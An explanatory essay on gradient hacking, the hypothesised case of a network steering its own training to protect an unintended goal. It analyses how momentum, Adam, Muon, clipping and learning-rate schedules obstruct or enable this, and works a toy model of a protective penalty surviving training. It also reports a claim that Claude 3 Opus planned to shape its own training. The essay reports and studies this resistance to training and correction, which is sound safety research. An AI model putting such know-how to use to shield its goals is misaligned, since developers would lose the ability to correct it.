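# How optimizer details obstruct or enable gradient hacking

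## What gradient hacking is, and the update rules it would have to survive

Gradient hacking is a hypothesised behaviour in which a neural network, or part of one, influences its own training updates so that they serve its own objective instead of reducing the training loss. The standard worry is that a network could acquire a goal its developers did not intend and then stop training from removing it. Nobody has shown this happening in a trained network. The literature, much of it on research forums, consists of proposals, toy constructions and arguments about what gradient descent allows. Most of the arguments assume gradient descent in its simplest form, but developers train large models with momentum, adaptive step sizes, weight decay, random batches, clipping and a schedule of step sizes. Each of these changes what a network would have to do to protect itself.

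### Narrow and broad senses

Discussions of gradient hacking usually start from an October 2019 forum post by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. The post proposed a network that checks its own objective and fails on purpose if training has changed it. LessWrong's reference page, *Gradient Hacking*, keeps to that narrow sense, in which a mesa-optimizer intentionally manipulates how gradient descent updates it, probably to preserve its goal. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network, or part of one, that itself searches for ways to reach some goal.

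*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026) uses "gradient hacking" more broadly, to mean that a model chooses outputs so that the resulting updates fit its objectives. Its case is a model that resists supervised fine-tuning (SFT) meant to bring out capabilities it has been hiding. Such a model would count as a gradient hacker even if the fine-tuning didn't threaten its goals.

Richard Ngo's *Gradient hacking* (2022) defined the phenomenon as a model using knowledge of its possible training trajectories that the training algorithm does not use, in order to influence its path over the medium term, even if the effect eventually disappears. Ngo later split the term. He now uses "exploration hacking" for cases such as a policy that knows which actions would earn high reward but never takes them, so that training never reinforces them. He uses "gradient hacking" only for exploiting gradient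 descent itself, and "credit hacking" for both. He also doubted that the category was a natural one. A model that could earn reward by taking over a datacenter, but never does so because it has learned to obey people, satisfies his definition even though it is only acting on a learned goal.

Exploration hacking and related strategies work through the training data. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from outputs it produces, so when it chooses an output it also chooses a training example. The update rule is a separate step that only turns a gradient into a change of weights, and momentum, Adam, weight decay and the other optimizer details are part of that step.

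### How each weight gets its gradient

Neuron $i$ has activity $a_i$, and the weight $w_{ij}$ connects it to neuron $j$. Neuron $j$ adds up its weighted inputs, $z_j = \sum_i w_{ij} a_i$, and outputs $a_j = \phi(z_j)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces a prediction, and the loss $L$ measures how bad the prediction is.

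Backpropagation then runs from the loss back towards the input. For each neuron it computes an error signal $\delta_j = \partial L / \partial z_j$, the rate at which the loss would change if $z_j$ rose slightly:

$$\delta_j = \phi'(z_j) \sum_k w_{jk}\,\delta_k, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = a_i\,\delta_j$$

Here $\phi'$ is the slope of $\phi$, and the sum runs over the neurons that $j$ feeds. One backward pass computes, for every weight, how fast the loss changes when that weight changes slightly and all the others stay fixed.

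A weight gets no gradient when any factor in the product on the right is zero. Its input may be zero ($a_i = 0$), the neuron it feeds may be saturated ($\phi'(z_j) = 0$, as happens in ReLU whenever the input is negative), or later parts of the network may not respond to that neuron on the current data. An idle circuit is a set of weights that implements some behaviour without affecting the loss on current training data, and it receives no loss gradient for one of these reasons. Such zeros are common. The smaller model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has 256 routed "experts" (parallel sub-blocks) in each layer and sends each token through 6 of them. The other 250 get no gradient from that token's prediction.

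### From gradient to update

Let $w_t$ be the weights after step $t$, $\eta_t$ the learning rate at that step, and $g_t$ the gradient on a random batch of $M$ examples $x_{t,1}, \dots, x_{t,M}$, with $\ell$ the loss on a single example:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \nabla \ell(w_{t-1}, x_{t,k})$$

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight against its gradient, in proportion to it:

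$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta_t\, g_t$$

Momentum follows a running average $m_t$ of past gradients instead, with $m_0 = 0$ and a constant $\beta$ between 0 and 1, often 0.9:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta_t\, m_t$$

Some implementations drop the factor $(1-\beta)$ and keep a discounted sum. A smaller learning rate makes up for the difference.

Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square. The second, $v_t$, is the second-moment estimate. All squares, roots and divisions act weight by weight:

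$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta_t \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, which matters only early in training. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) gives $\beta_1 = 0.9$ with $\beta_2$ at 0.95 or 0.999 as common settings.

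AdamW adds weight decay of strength $\lambda$ and keeps it outside the division:

$$w_t = (1 - \eta_t \lambda)\, w_{t-1} - \eta_t \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \varepsilon}$$

An L2 penalty adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss and therefore $\lambda w$ to the gradient. Under SGD this is equivalent to weight decay, but Adam divides the extra term along with the rest of the gradient. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the penalty therefore pulls harder on weights whose gradients vary little than on weights whose gradients vary a lot.

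Gradient clipping acts before any of these rules. With a limit $c$ and the norm $\|g_t\|$ (the square root of the sum of squares over all the weights in the model), it replaces the gradient by

$$g_t \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\|g_t\|}\right)$$

The learning-rate schedule fixes $\eta_t$ in advance. A typical one rises for $T_w$ steps to a peak $\eta_{\max}$, stays there until step $T_s$, and then falls along half a cosine wave to $\eta_{\min}$ at the last step $T$:

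$$\eta_t = \begin{cases} \eta_{\max}\, t/T_w & t \le T_w \\ \eta_{\max} & T_w < t \le T_s \\ \eta_{\min} + \tfrac12(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi (t-T_s)}{T-T_s}\right) & t > T_s \end{cases}$$

Setting $T_s = T_w$ removes the flat stretch and gives the older warmup-plus-cosine schedule.

One more rule has become hard to leave out. Muon, which dates from 2024, treats each weight matrix $W$ as a unit. With $G_t$ the gradient for an $n \times p$ matrix, $\mu$ the momentum constant and $\gamma$ a fixed scale, DeepSeek's version is

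$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad W_t = (1-\eta_t\lambda) W_{t-1} - \eta_t\, \gamma \sqrt{\max(n,p)}\;\mathrm{orth}(\mu M_t + G_t)$$

Any matrix factors into two sets of directions and a list of strengths, called singular values. The operation $\mathrm{orth}$ keeps the directions and sets every singular value to about 1, so the update moves the weights about as far in directions where the gradient has been weak as in directions where it has been strong.

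### One weight, four gradients

Suppose a single weight starts at 1 and receives the gradients 2, 2, 0 and −1. The learning rate is 0.1 throughout, $\beta = \beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon$ is negligible. Each entry gives the change in the weight at that step, with its new value in brackets.

| Step | Gradient | SGD | Momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.200 (0.800) | −0.020 (0.980) | −0.100 (0.900) |
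| 2 | 2 | −0.200 (0.600) | −0.038 (0.942) | −0.100 (0.800) |
| 3 | 0 | 0 (0.600) | −0.034 (0.908) | −0.078 (0.722) |
| 4 | −1 | +0.100 (0.700) | −0.021 (0.887) | −0.041 (0.681) |

At step 3 the gradient is zero and SGD leaves the weight alone, while momentum and Adam keep lowering it. At step 4 the gradient favours a higher weight, and both still lower it. If the gradient then stays at zero, momentum goes on to take off another 0.187 and brings the weight to rest at 0.700, exactly where SGD left it. For a fixed list of gradients, then, momentum spreads the movement out over time and leaves the total unchanged. (In a real network the list is not fixed, because each gradient depends on where the earlier steps have put the weights.)

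If all four gradients were divided by a thousand, the SGD and momentum columns would also shrink a thousandfold, but the Adam column would stay the same because Adam's divisor shrinks with the gradient. AdamW with $\lambda = 0.1$ would also multiply the weight by 0.99 at every step, including step 3. If the gradient over the whole model had norm 10 at step 1 and the clipping limit were 1, this weight's gradient would fall from 2 to 0.2 because of the other weights' gradients.

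### What large models train with

Laboratories that publish their training recipes have been moving from AdamW to Muon. *On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen, 2026) reports that the highest-scoring language models with a disclosed optimizer all use Muon, a variant of it, or AdamW, and that Muon and its variants are heavily overrepresented. Muon's claimed advantage, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, is that it reaches the same validation loss as AdamW in roughly half the steps.

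*DeepSeek-V4* reports a full set of optimizer settings. Muon updates most of the weights, with momentum 0.95. AdamW updates the embeddings, the output layer and the normalisation weights, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-20}$. Both use a weight decay of 0.1. The smaller model's learning rate rises over 2,000 steps to $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$, stays there for most of training and ends at a tenth of that. This model trained on 32 trillion tokens in batches of up to 75.5 million tokens, or more than 420,000 steps, so the warmup is less than 0.5% of the run.

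DeepSeek's next report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), splits the query weights in attention by head and applies Muon to each head separately. It says that results from GLM-5 and Kimi-K3 also support this change. To save memory, it also replaces Adam for the embeddings and output layer with a momentum-based update followed by a balancing step. Smaller research runs use similar recipes, and none of the recipes here is plain SGD. *More Expressive Feedforward Layers* (2026) describes $\beta_2 = 0.95$, weight decay 0.1 and a clipping limit of 1.0 as standard practice for AdamW, and *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) uses the same decay and limit with both Muon and AdamW.

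### Millidge's five properties

The strongest argument against gradient hacking nevertheless starts from plain gradient descent. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (Beren Millidge, Conjecture, 2023) lists five properties of the idealised algorithm that any self-protecting subnetwork (a set of weights that acts to keep itself unmodified) would have to get around.

1. It is simultaneous. Every weight gets its exact sensitivity and all of them move at once, independently. A subnetwork with a differentiable connection to the loss cannot shield any part of itself.
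2. It is maximal. The weights move in the direction of steepest descent. Merely finding some direction that lowers the loss, as a genetic algorithm does, would leave room for one subnetwork to do harm while another pays for it.
3. It is stateless. Each update depends on the present gradient alone, so a low loss in the past buys no tolerance now, and a promise of low loss later buys none either.
4. It is first-order. It uses slopes and ignores how changes to different weights interact. A tripwire that would cause a huge loss if training altered some circuit has no deterrent effect: gradient descent trips it and then optimizes away the damage.
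5. It is infinitesimal. The gradient describes an arbitrarily small move, whatever the real step size, so a cliff in the loss just beside the current weights does not register.

Suppose a subnetwork H makes another part of the network, X, output something wrong. In a single step, gradient descent degrades H's internal representations, scrambles its inputs, weakens its connections to X, makes X less responsive to H, and reduces X's influence on the output. Millidge concluded that under the ideal algorithm it is "probably impossible" for a gradient hacker to form or to last for long. He limited the claim to supervised learning on independent samples from a fixed distribution, where the model's outputs don't affect its future data.

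Real training breaks all five properties somewhere.

| Detail | Property it breaks | How |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Stateless | Every update contains earlier gradients, discounted by β per step |
| Adam | Stateless, maximal | Two averages carry over between steps, and the division turns the step away from steepest descent |
| Muon | Stateless, maximal, simultaneous | Momentum carries over, and each weight's step depends on its whole matrix |
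| Weight decay | Maximal | Weights shrink whether or not that lowers the loss |
| Minibatches | Simultaneous | Each weight's sensitivity is exact only for the examples in the batch |
| Clipping | Simultaneous | A large gradient anywhere shrinks the update everywhere |
| Finite learning rate | Infinitesimal and, in effect, first-order | The loss after a step of real length depends on curvature |
| Schedule | Stateless | The same gradient moves a weight further at one step than at another |

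Millidge named some of these gaps himself: clipping, minibatches, badly conditioned regions where descent is slow, and any stop-gradients in the architecture (operations that pass a value forward but block the gradient on the way back). He left out momentum, weight decay and schedules. He also expected better optimizers to make gradient hacking harder, because a good preconditioner rescales the gradient to suit the local shape of the loss, which speeds up descent in the flat regions where a hacker might persist. Adam's division is a crude preconditioner, so on this view Adam should make it harder for a self-protecting subnetwork to survive.

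An optimizer's departure from pure gradient descent creates an opening for gradient hacking only if a subnetwork can exploit it. Momentum gives the optimizer a state, but that state consists of past gradients, so if those gradients opposed the subnetwork, momentum keeps opposing it for a while. Weight decay hurts the subnetwork because it shrinks idle circuits that pure gradient descent could leave untouched forever.

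There is better evidence that real optimizers do not remove everything the loss penalises, even in one dimension with nothing resisting the updates. Dereich and colleagues proved that on a class of simple quadratic problems, where the loss is the squared distance to a random data point, Adam converges to the minimum if and only if the data are symmetrically distributed. SGD converges either way. Roughly, a large gradient increases the number Adam divides it by, so rare large gradients count for less than they should and the weights settle away from the minimum. Do and colleagues proved a similar failure for Muon at almost every batch size. In both cases the error shrinks as batches grow, and large runs use enormous batches, so the error may well be tiny in practice.

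### Four ways to shield a subnetwork

Leo Gao's *Obstacles to gradient hacking* (2021) reported an attempt to build a gradient hacker by hand. The design had an honest subnetwork that works on the training task and a second subnetwork that learns a hidden task from data the model derives from its own inputs. An enforcement mechanism spoils the honest subnetwork's output whenever the second subnetwork does badly, so that lowering the loss means getting better at the hidden task. Gradients have to pass through the enforcement mechanism, or the second subnetwork learns nothing. But they must not change the mechanism or the definition of the hidden task, because training would then make the hidden task easier and easier and eventually disconnect the whole apparatus. Gao listed four ways to protect the mechanism and the task definition from such changes.

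- The architecture could supply them, as fixed operations without trainable weights. An attention layer comes close to the comparison that enforcement requires, but only if its queries and keys had unit length, and the trick would not carry over reliably to other architectures.
- A stop-gradient could block the updates. The network might use one that its designers put there, learn a staircase function with flat steps, or exploit rounding errors. Gao saw no obvious way to learn a stable staircase, and a stop-gradient inside the enforcement mechanism would also starve the second subnetwork.
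- Another component could hold the protected weights in place, because it relies on their present values and its own gradients reverse any small change. This needs the present values to be optimal for that other component, which will otherwise move them to suit itself. Gao thought it unstable.
- The network could multiply the protected part's output by zero. The part then gets no gradient, and it has no influence on anything else during training either.

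Some current models use stop-gradients. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a module that drafts several tokens ahead to speed up generation. During post-training, the module learns alongside the main network, but its objective sends no gradient into that network. The main network is still trained on its own objectives, so the stop-gradient doesn't shield any part of it from that training.

A commenter on Gao's post suggested a fifth method, redundancy. If two circuits can each produce a behaviour on their own, changing any single weight leaves the output unchanged, so every weight in them should have a gradient near zero. A reply gave a short proof against this. Let $C(f_1, f_2)$ combine the outputs of the two copies, and suppose neither copy receives any gradient wherever they agree. Then $h(x) = C(x,x)$ has derivative $\partial C/\partial f_1 + \partial C/\partial f_2 = 0$ for every $x$, so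 $h$ is constant, and the value on which the copies agree cannot affect the output.

The proof is valid under its assumptions, but they are strong. It rules out only a combination that protects every value on which the copies might agree, whereas a self-protecting subnetwork needs protection at just one value. For example, if $C = \min(1, f_1 + f_2)$ and both copies output 1, then $C$ is 1, both gradients are zero, and removing either copy would not change $C$. The gradients are zero because the function is flat there, and the second copy keeps the pair well inside the flat region.

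### The state of the evidence

Gao's group produced neither a working example nor a proof that none exists. Millidge also tried and failed to build toy gradient hackers by hand, though he said this might reflect his own lack of creativity. In March 2026, *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* still said that "we lack convincing empirical evidence". One commenter on it called gradient hacking in reinforcement learning well established. Another asked for a source and said their one attempt to elicit it had not worked very well.

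The boldest claim of gradient hacking in a deployed model concerns Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024. Fiora Starlight's *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (2026) sets out a hypothesis from the pseudonymous writer Janus that the model talked itself into virtuous frames of mind, which reinforcement learning then strengthened. In one experiment, the prompt told the model that training would follow, and the model sometimes wrote out plans to shape that training. Starlight concedes that the model was probably not shaping its training on purpose under natural conditions. The proposed mechanism also works entirely through the model's outputs, so even if Janus is right, the case doesn't show whether a subnetwork can survive an update rule that works against it. The only evidence on that question comes from derivations, hand-built or meta-learned toy networks, and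 studies of how optimizers behave when nothing is trying to exploit them.

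## A network that fails if its objective is changed: step size, curvature and schedules

Hubinger's 2019 post *Gradient hacking* describes a model that checks its objective and fails if it has changed, an idea from a footnote in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper he co-wrote. He reasoned that gradient descent would leave the objective alone, because each partial derivative measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, and any change to the objective on its own would trigger the failure. The model would only need to create "a ridge in the loss landscape" that pushes updates in the intended direction, without having to move the minima of the loss.

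Hubinger accepted that if the model ever reached the point of failing, gradient descent would probably remove the check. He wrote that the strategy depended on never reaching that point.

He worried more about a second case, in which developers can run their transparency tools only once, after training. A deceptive model that knew this might steer its own updates so that the final network behaved the same way without any detectable deceptive reasoning. It could, for instance, write down a commitment that later versions of the model would follow. He proposed running the tools throughout training. The second case relies on stored outputs, whereas the check-and-fail example depends entirely on how a gradient responds to a failure that has not happened.

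### Why the gradient does not register the failure

For a smooth loss and a small change $h$ in a weight $\theta$,

$$L(\theta + h) \approx L(\theta) + h\,L'(\theta), \qquad L(\theta - h) \approx L(\theta) - h\,L'(\theta)$$

To first order, if a slight increase in the weight raises the loss, an equal decrease lowers it by the same amount, so a network cannot penalise both changes. Readers of the post raised versions of this objection, and Hubinger had reportedly stopped endorsing the example by November 2022.

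The failure could instead begin only when the weight has moved some distance from its present value, but Millidge noted that such a cliff does not show up in the gradient. Suppose the training loss pushes the weight upwards with slope 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.01. Each step moves the weight by 0.001, as it would without the check, until the weight crosses the threshold and the model starts to fail. A vertical step in the loss adds no slope on the far side either, so the gradient does not push the weight back, and training repairs the damage by changing other weights.

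Neural networks compute continuous functions, so a real threshold would be a steep ramp, and on the ramp the gradient does point back. But if the ramp is narrower than 0.001, the weight can jump across it in a single update, without gradient descent evaluating the slope there. An update is therefore more likely to skip the ramp when the ramp is narrower or the learning rate is higher.

### A smooth penalty

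A penalty that grows gradually avoids both problems. It has no slope at the protected value, but it pushes back as soon as the weight moves. The toy model below is original to this text. Let $x$ be the distance a protected weight has moved, $g$ the slope of the training loss that pulls the weight, and $k$ the strength of the penalty. The penalty is part of the network, so $k$ is a trainable weight too, restricted here to values of zero or more.

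$$L(x,k) = -g x + k x^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = -g + 2kx, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial k} = x^2$$

The weight settles where the first gradient is zero, at $x = g/(2k)$, which is 0.005 for $g = 0.1$ and $k = 10$. Without the penalty, a learning rate of 0.01 would move the weight that far in five steps and then keep moving it, so the penalty does protect the weight.

However, the second gradient is positive whenever $x$ is not zero, so training keeps lowering $k$. At the resting point each step lowers it by $\eta g^2/(4k^2)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Treating the steps as continuous time gives

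$$\frac{dk}{dt} = -\frac{\eta g^2}{4k^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad k^3 = k_0^3 - \tfrac34\,\eta g^2 t \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{4k_0^3}{3\,\eta\, g^2}$$

For these numbers, $T$ is about 13 million steps. The smaller DeepSeek-V4 model trained for a little over 420,000 steps, in which $k$ would fall only from 10 to about 9.9. Plain gradient descent would eventually remove the penalty, as Millidge's argument predicts, but far too slowly to matter in this example. The result is sensitive to the pull, because a slope ten times as steep makes $T$ a hundred times shorter.

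The derivation assumes that $x$ settles much faster than $k$ changes. This is easily true at $k = 10$, where each step closes a fifth of $x$'s remaining distance and lowers $k$ by only 0.00000025. The assumption fails only once $k$ has fallen to about 0.2, which affects about the last hundred steps. The derivation also assumes a constant pull, exact gradients and no weight decay (which would shrink $k$ directly). Noisy gradients speed up the process because they keep $x$ moving, and the change in $k$ depends on the square of $x$. If the noise in the gradient of $x$ has a standard deviation of 1, the process takes fewer than 2 million steps instead of 13 million.

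Adam needs only about 1,000 steps to bring the strength $k$ to zero, because its divisor shrinks with the gradient. Each step lowers $k$ by about 0.01, so $T$ is roughly $k_0/\eta$. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$ it takes even fewer steps, because the gradient of $k$ grows as $k$ falls and Adam's divisor lags behind. Adam is this fast only if $k$ has no other source of gradient. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 were added to the gradient, Adam would divide by roughly 0.01, and the systematic drift to zero would take about 130,000 steps.

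A ReLU network can also produce a kink, which the objection from smoothness does not cover. If the penalty is $k|x|$ instead of $kx^2$, with $k$ larger than $g$, it pushes back at full strength on both sides of zero. An infinitely small step size would then hold $x$ exactly at zero, and $k$ would receive no gradient. With a finite step size, $x$ keeps crossing the kink, at an average distance of about $\eta k/2$. This gives $k$ a gradient, and plain gradient descent reduces $k$ to $g$ in about 85,000 steps. The finite step size alone causes this decay, which is much faster than with the smooth penalty.

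The penalty can last if $k$ does something useful elsewhere. Suppose that moving $k$ away from 10 adds an extra $\tfrac{c}{2}(k-10)^2$ to the training loss. With $c = 0.001$, $k$ settles at 9.975, which is a local minimum of the loss, so neither SGD nor Adam would remove the penalty. Such a minimum exists for any $c$ above about 0.000017. This is Gao's third method of protection, in which another component holds the protected weights in place. The protection lasts only while no other weights can take over the useful work, and in a large network others often can.

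### The limit on steepness

Since $T$ grows with the cube of $k$, a steeper penalty looks like an easy way to last longer. The step size sets a limit. If $d$ is the distance of $x$ from its resting point, one step of gradient descent changes it to

$$d_{t+1} = (1 - 2\eta k)\, d_t$$

The curvature of the loss along $x$ (its second derivative) is $2k$. If the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, the factor in brackets is below −1, and $x$ overshoots the resting point by more at every step. At a learning rate of 0.01, this happens when $k$ exceeds 100.

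Suppose $k$ is 150 and $x$ starts at zero. The swings in $x$ double at every step, and $k$ falls faster and faster because its gradient is $x^2$. In a step-by-step calculation, $x$ swings past 100, taking the protected weight far from its original value, and $k$ reaches zero at the 20th step. A shallower penalty with $k = 99$ would last about 13 billion steps at the same learning rate.

In a network with many weights, the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, gives the curvature in every direction, and the same limit applies to each direction separately. The largest curvature is called the sharpness. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness of small networks while training them with gradients computed on the full dataset. One was a fully connected network trained on 5,000 pictures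 from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. At a learning rate of 0.01, its sharpness rose to 200, which is $2/\eta$. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. But training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered around 200. They called this regime the edge of stability and found it across many architectures and tasks.

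The rise in sharpness seems to be a general tendency. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) describes it as an alignment in which, through most of training, the direction that lowers the loss also raises the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues followed the path that infinitely small steps would take in a larger image classifier, a VGG network, and the sharpness climbed from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A learning rate low enough to stay stable along that whole path would have needed at least 16,622 steps. A rate of 0.16, for which the sharpness limit is 12.5, trained the network in 329 steps. An ordinary learning rate thus kept this network out of regions almost 180 times as sharp as that limit, which it would otherwise have entered.

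Nobody fully understands why training does not diverge at the edge of stability. One possible reason, seen in the toy model, is that the oscillations themselves may lower the curvature. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a simple function on which gradient descent oscillates, converges, and ends with a sharpness just below $2/\eta$. They analysed its path rigorously over a large region. Gradient descent on their function settles near the limit, whereas the toy penalty overshoots and disappears, so real networks may well lose a steep penalty less completely than the toy model does.

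### Momentum and Adam allow steeper penalties

Momentum raises the limit considerably. For the running-average form, the limit on curvature is

$$\frac{2(1+\beta)}{\eta\,(1-\beta)}$$

With $\beta = 0.9$ this is $38/\eta$, 19 times the limit for plain gradient descent. The form that keeps a discounted sum of gradients has a limit of $3.8/\eta$, which is equivalent once the learning rate is adjusted. In both forms, averaging cancels much of the back-and-forth movement and leaves steady movement intact. In the toy model with momentum, $k = 150$ is comfortably stable and the penalty would last about 45 billion steps. Momentum therefore helps this kind of gradient hacker, provided the penalty is in place.

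Adam's limit has the same number in it but applies to a different quantity. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, studied the preconditioned sharpness, the largest curvature after rescaling every weight by Adam's current divisor. For a single weight with curvature $a$ and second-moment estimate $v$, the condition for stability is roughly

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{v}} < \frac{38}{\eta}$$

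In full-batch training on image tasks, the preconditioned sharpness rose to $38/\eta$ and stayed there. The same held, with the appropriate limits, for eight adaptive optimizers including AdamW. *Taming Curvature* (2026) uses 38 as the working figure for training transformers. Weight decay barely changes the limit. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) derives the limit for AdamW with decay strength $\lambda$ by replacing $2/\eta$ with $2/\eta - \lambda$. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, this subtracts 0.1 from about 6,667.

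The ordinary sharpness kept rising under Adam even after the preconditioned sharpness had levelled off. Cohen and colleagues (2022) traced the cause by examining 200 steps of training. When the preconditioned sharpness crosses the limit, the weights start to oscillate and the gradients grow. Larger gradients increase the second-moment estimate, so Adam takes smaller steps in that direction and the oscillations die down. The gradients then shrink, the curvature keeps rising, and the cycle repeats. Adam can therefore adapt to high-curvature regions and stay in them, whereas plain gradient descent is forced out.

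This happened mainly at low learning rates or with a small $\beta_2$, which lets the second-moment estimate adapt quickly. At a higher learning rate, the instability ended when the network moved to a flatter region, much as it does without Adam. Among networks trained at comparable speed, Adam found much sharper solutions than momentum did. Adam still puts some pressure on curvature, however. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) compared RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without momentum, with a version modified to remove the effect of the oscillations on curvature. Unmodified RMSProp moved over time into regions of lower curvature, where it could take larger steps.

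The table shows how many steps $k$ takes to reach zero in the toy model, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a pull of 0.1.

| Optimizer | Starting at k = 10 | Starting at k = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 13 million | 20 |
| Momentum, β = 0.9 | 13 million | 45 billion |
| Adam | about 1,000 | about 15,000 or more |

Adam tolerates the steep penalty but removes it fairly quickly, because the removal time grows roughly in proportion to $k$ rather than $k^3$.

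### Warmup, peak rate and late decay

All of these limits depend on the learning rate, so they change with the schedule during training. The limit on curvature falls during warmup. Cohen and colleagues trained translation transformers with a 40,000-step warmup, and the preconditioned sharpness first rose to the limit or just short of it, then followed the limit down. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) also found that language models start in sharp regions and move to flatter ones. It concludes that a higher peak rate needs a longer warmup to keep the rate low until the sharpness has fallen. In its experiments, however, doubling the peak rate from $2^{-8}$ to $2^{-7}$ left the best warmup length unchanged at 1,024 steps. Warmup would tend to flatten a steep penalty that existed at that stage, but a network that has barely begun to learn is unlikely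 to contain a self-protecting subnetwork.

The limit on preconditioned sharpness is lowest when the learning rate peaks. For the weights that AdamW updates in DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, the peak rate is $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$, which gives a limit of about 140,000. The rate then falls to a tenth of its peak by the end of training, raising the limit to about 1.4 million.

Cohen and colleagues trained a network to the edge of stability at a learning rate of 2/200, then cut the rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately started to rise and stopped only when it reached the new limit. The higher learning rate had been limiting the curvature without removing the pressure towards sharper regions.

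Language models show a similar pattern. When Kalra and colleagues trained transformers with AdamW, the preconditioned sharpness fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed at the limit while the rate was constant, and rose again as the rate decayed. For the open model OLMo-2 7B, they used critical sharpness, a measure that takes less compute. It is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next update would increase the loss. Critical sharpness fell early in training, then rose through the rest of pre-training on 4 trillion tokens and through a further stage in which the learning rate decayed linearly to zero.

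Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*. They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 AdamW runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, cancelled its negative curvature, and simulated further training at various multiples of the actual learning rate. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate but diverged at 1.2. Many checkpoints were similarly close to the edge of stability.

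Training did not stay at the edge in two situations. With small batches, the curvature stayed well below the limit after the early phase. Cutting the learning rate raised the limit. After a large enough cut, the curvature did not reach the new limit for the rest of the run, though after smaller cuts it sometimes did.

In the toy model with plain gradient descent, a penalty of $k = 150$ collapses in 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. At a rate of 0.001, the stability limit on $k$ is 1,000, so the same penalty is stable and would last hundreds of billions of steps. Decaying the learning rate late in training therefore helps a steep penalty by removing the instability and slowing the erosion of $k$. Under Adam, the slower erosion matters more. Adam moves a weight whose gradient has a constant sign by roughly the sum of the remaining learning rates, so a penalty that forms late enough can survive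 to the end of training. Adam would need about 37,000 steps to remove $k = 10$ at DeepSeek's peak rate, and about 370,000 at the final rate.

A schedule that holds the peak rate for longer should therefore leave less room for such penalties than one that decays from early on. Developers cannot simply raise the peak as well, because when Cai and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.04, the highest stable rate averaged only about a tenth of the actual rate, and the final loss was worse. They also left Muon for future work, which is a significant gap because Muon updates most of the weights in DeepSeek's recent models. All of these studies measured ordinary networks. They show that late training tolerates steep regions, but they give no reason to think a protective penalty would form there.

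A steep rise in one loss need not stop training on another. Kalra and colleagues trained the pre-trained OLMo-2 7B on a further billion tokens, mixing mathematics with different shares of the original data. When the mix was mostly mathematics, the original pre-training loss was about ten times as sharp along the update direction as the losses on the other tasks they tested. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, typically improved most when the updates were large enough to leave the region where the pre-training loss is low, while scores on a broad knowledge test were best when the model stayed inside it. So a check that ruined only the model's general text prediction would offer little protection against fine-tuning on something else, unless the failure also raised the new training loss.

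### Flat regions and preconditioning

Millidge's post for Conjecture described how flat directions in the loss could instead protect a gradient hacker. A loss is badly conditioned when its curvature differs greatly between directions. The direction with the highest curvature limits the step size, which makes progress in the flattest direction very slow. If the largest and smallest curvatures are $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$, gradient descent at its stability limit needs on the order of $a_{\max}/(2a_{\min})$ steps to make real progress in the flattest direction. That can be longer than an entire training run, so Millidge thought better preconditioners would make gradient hacking harder.

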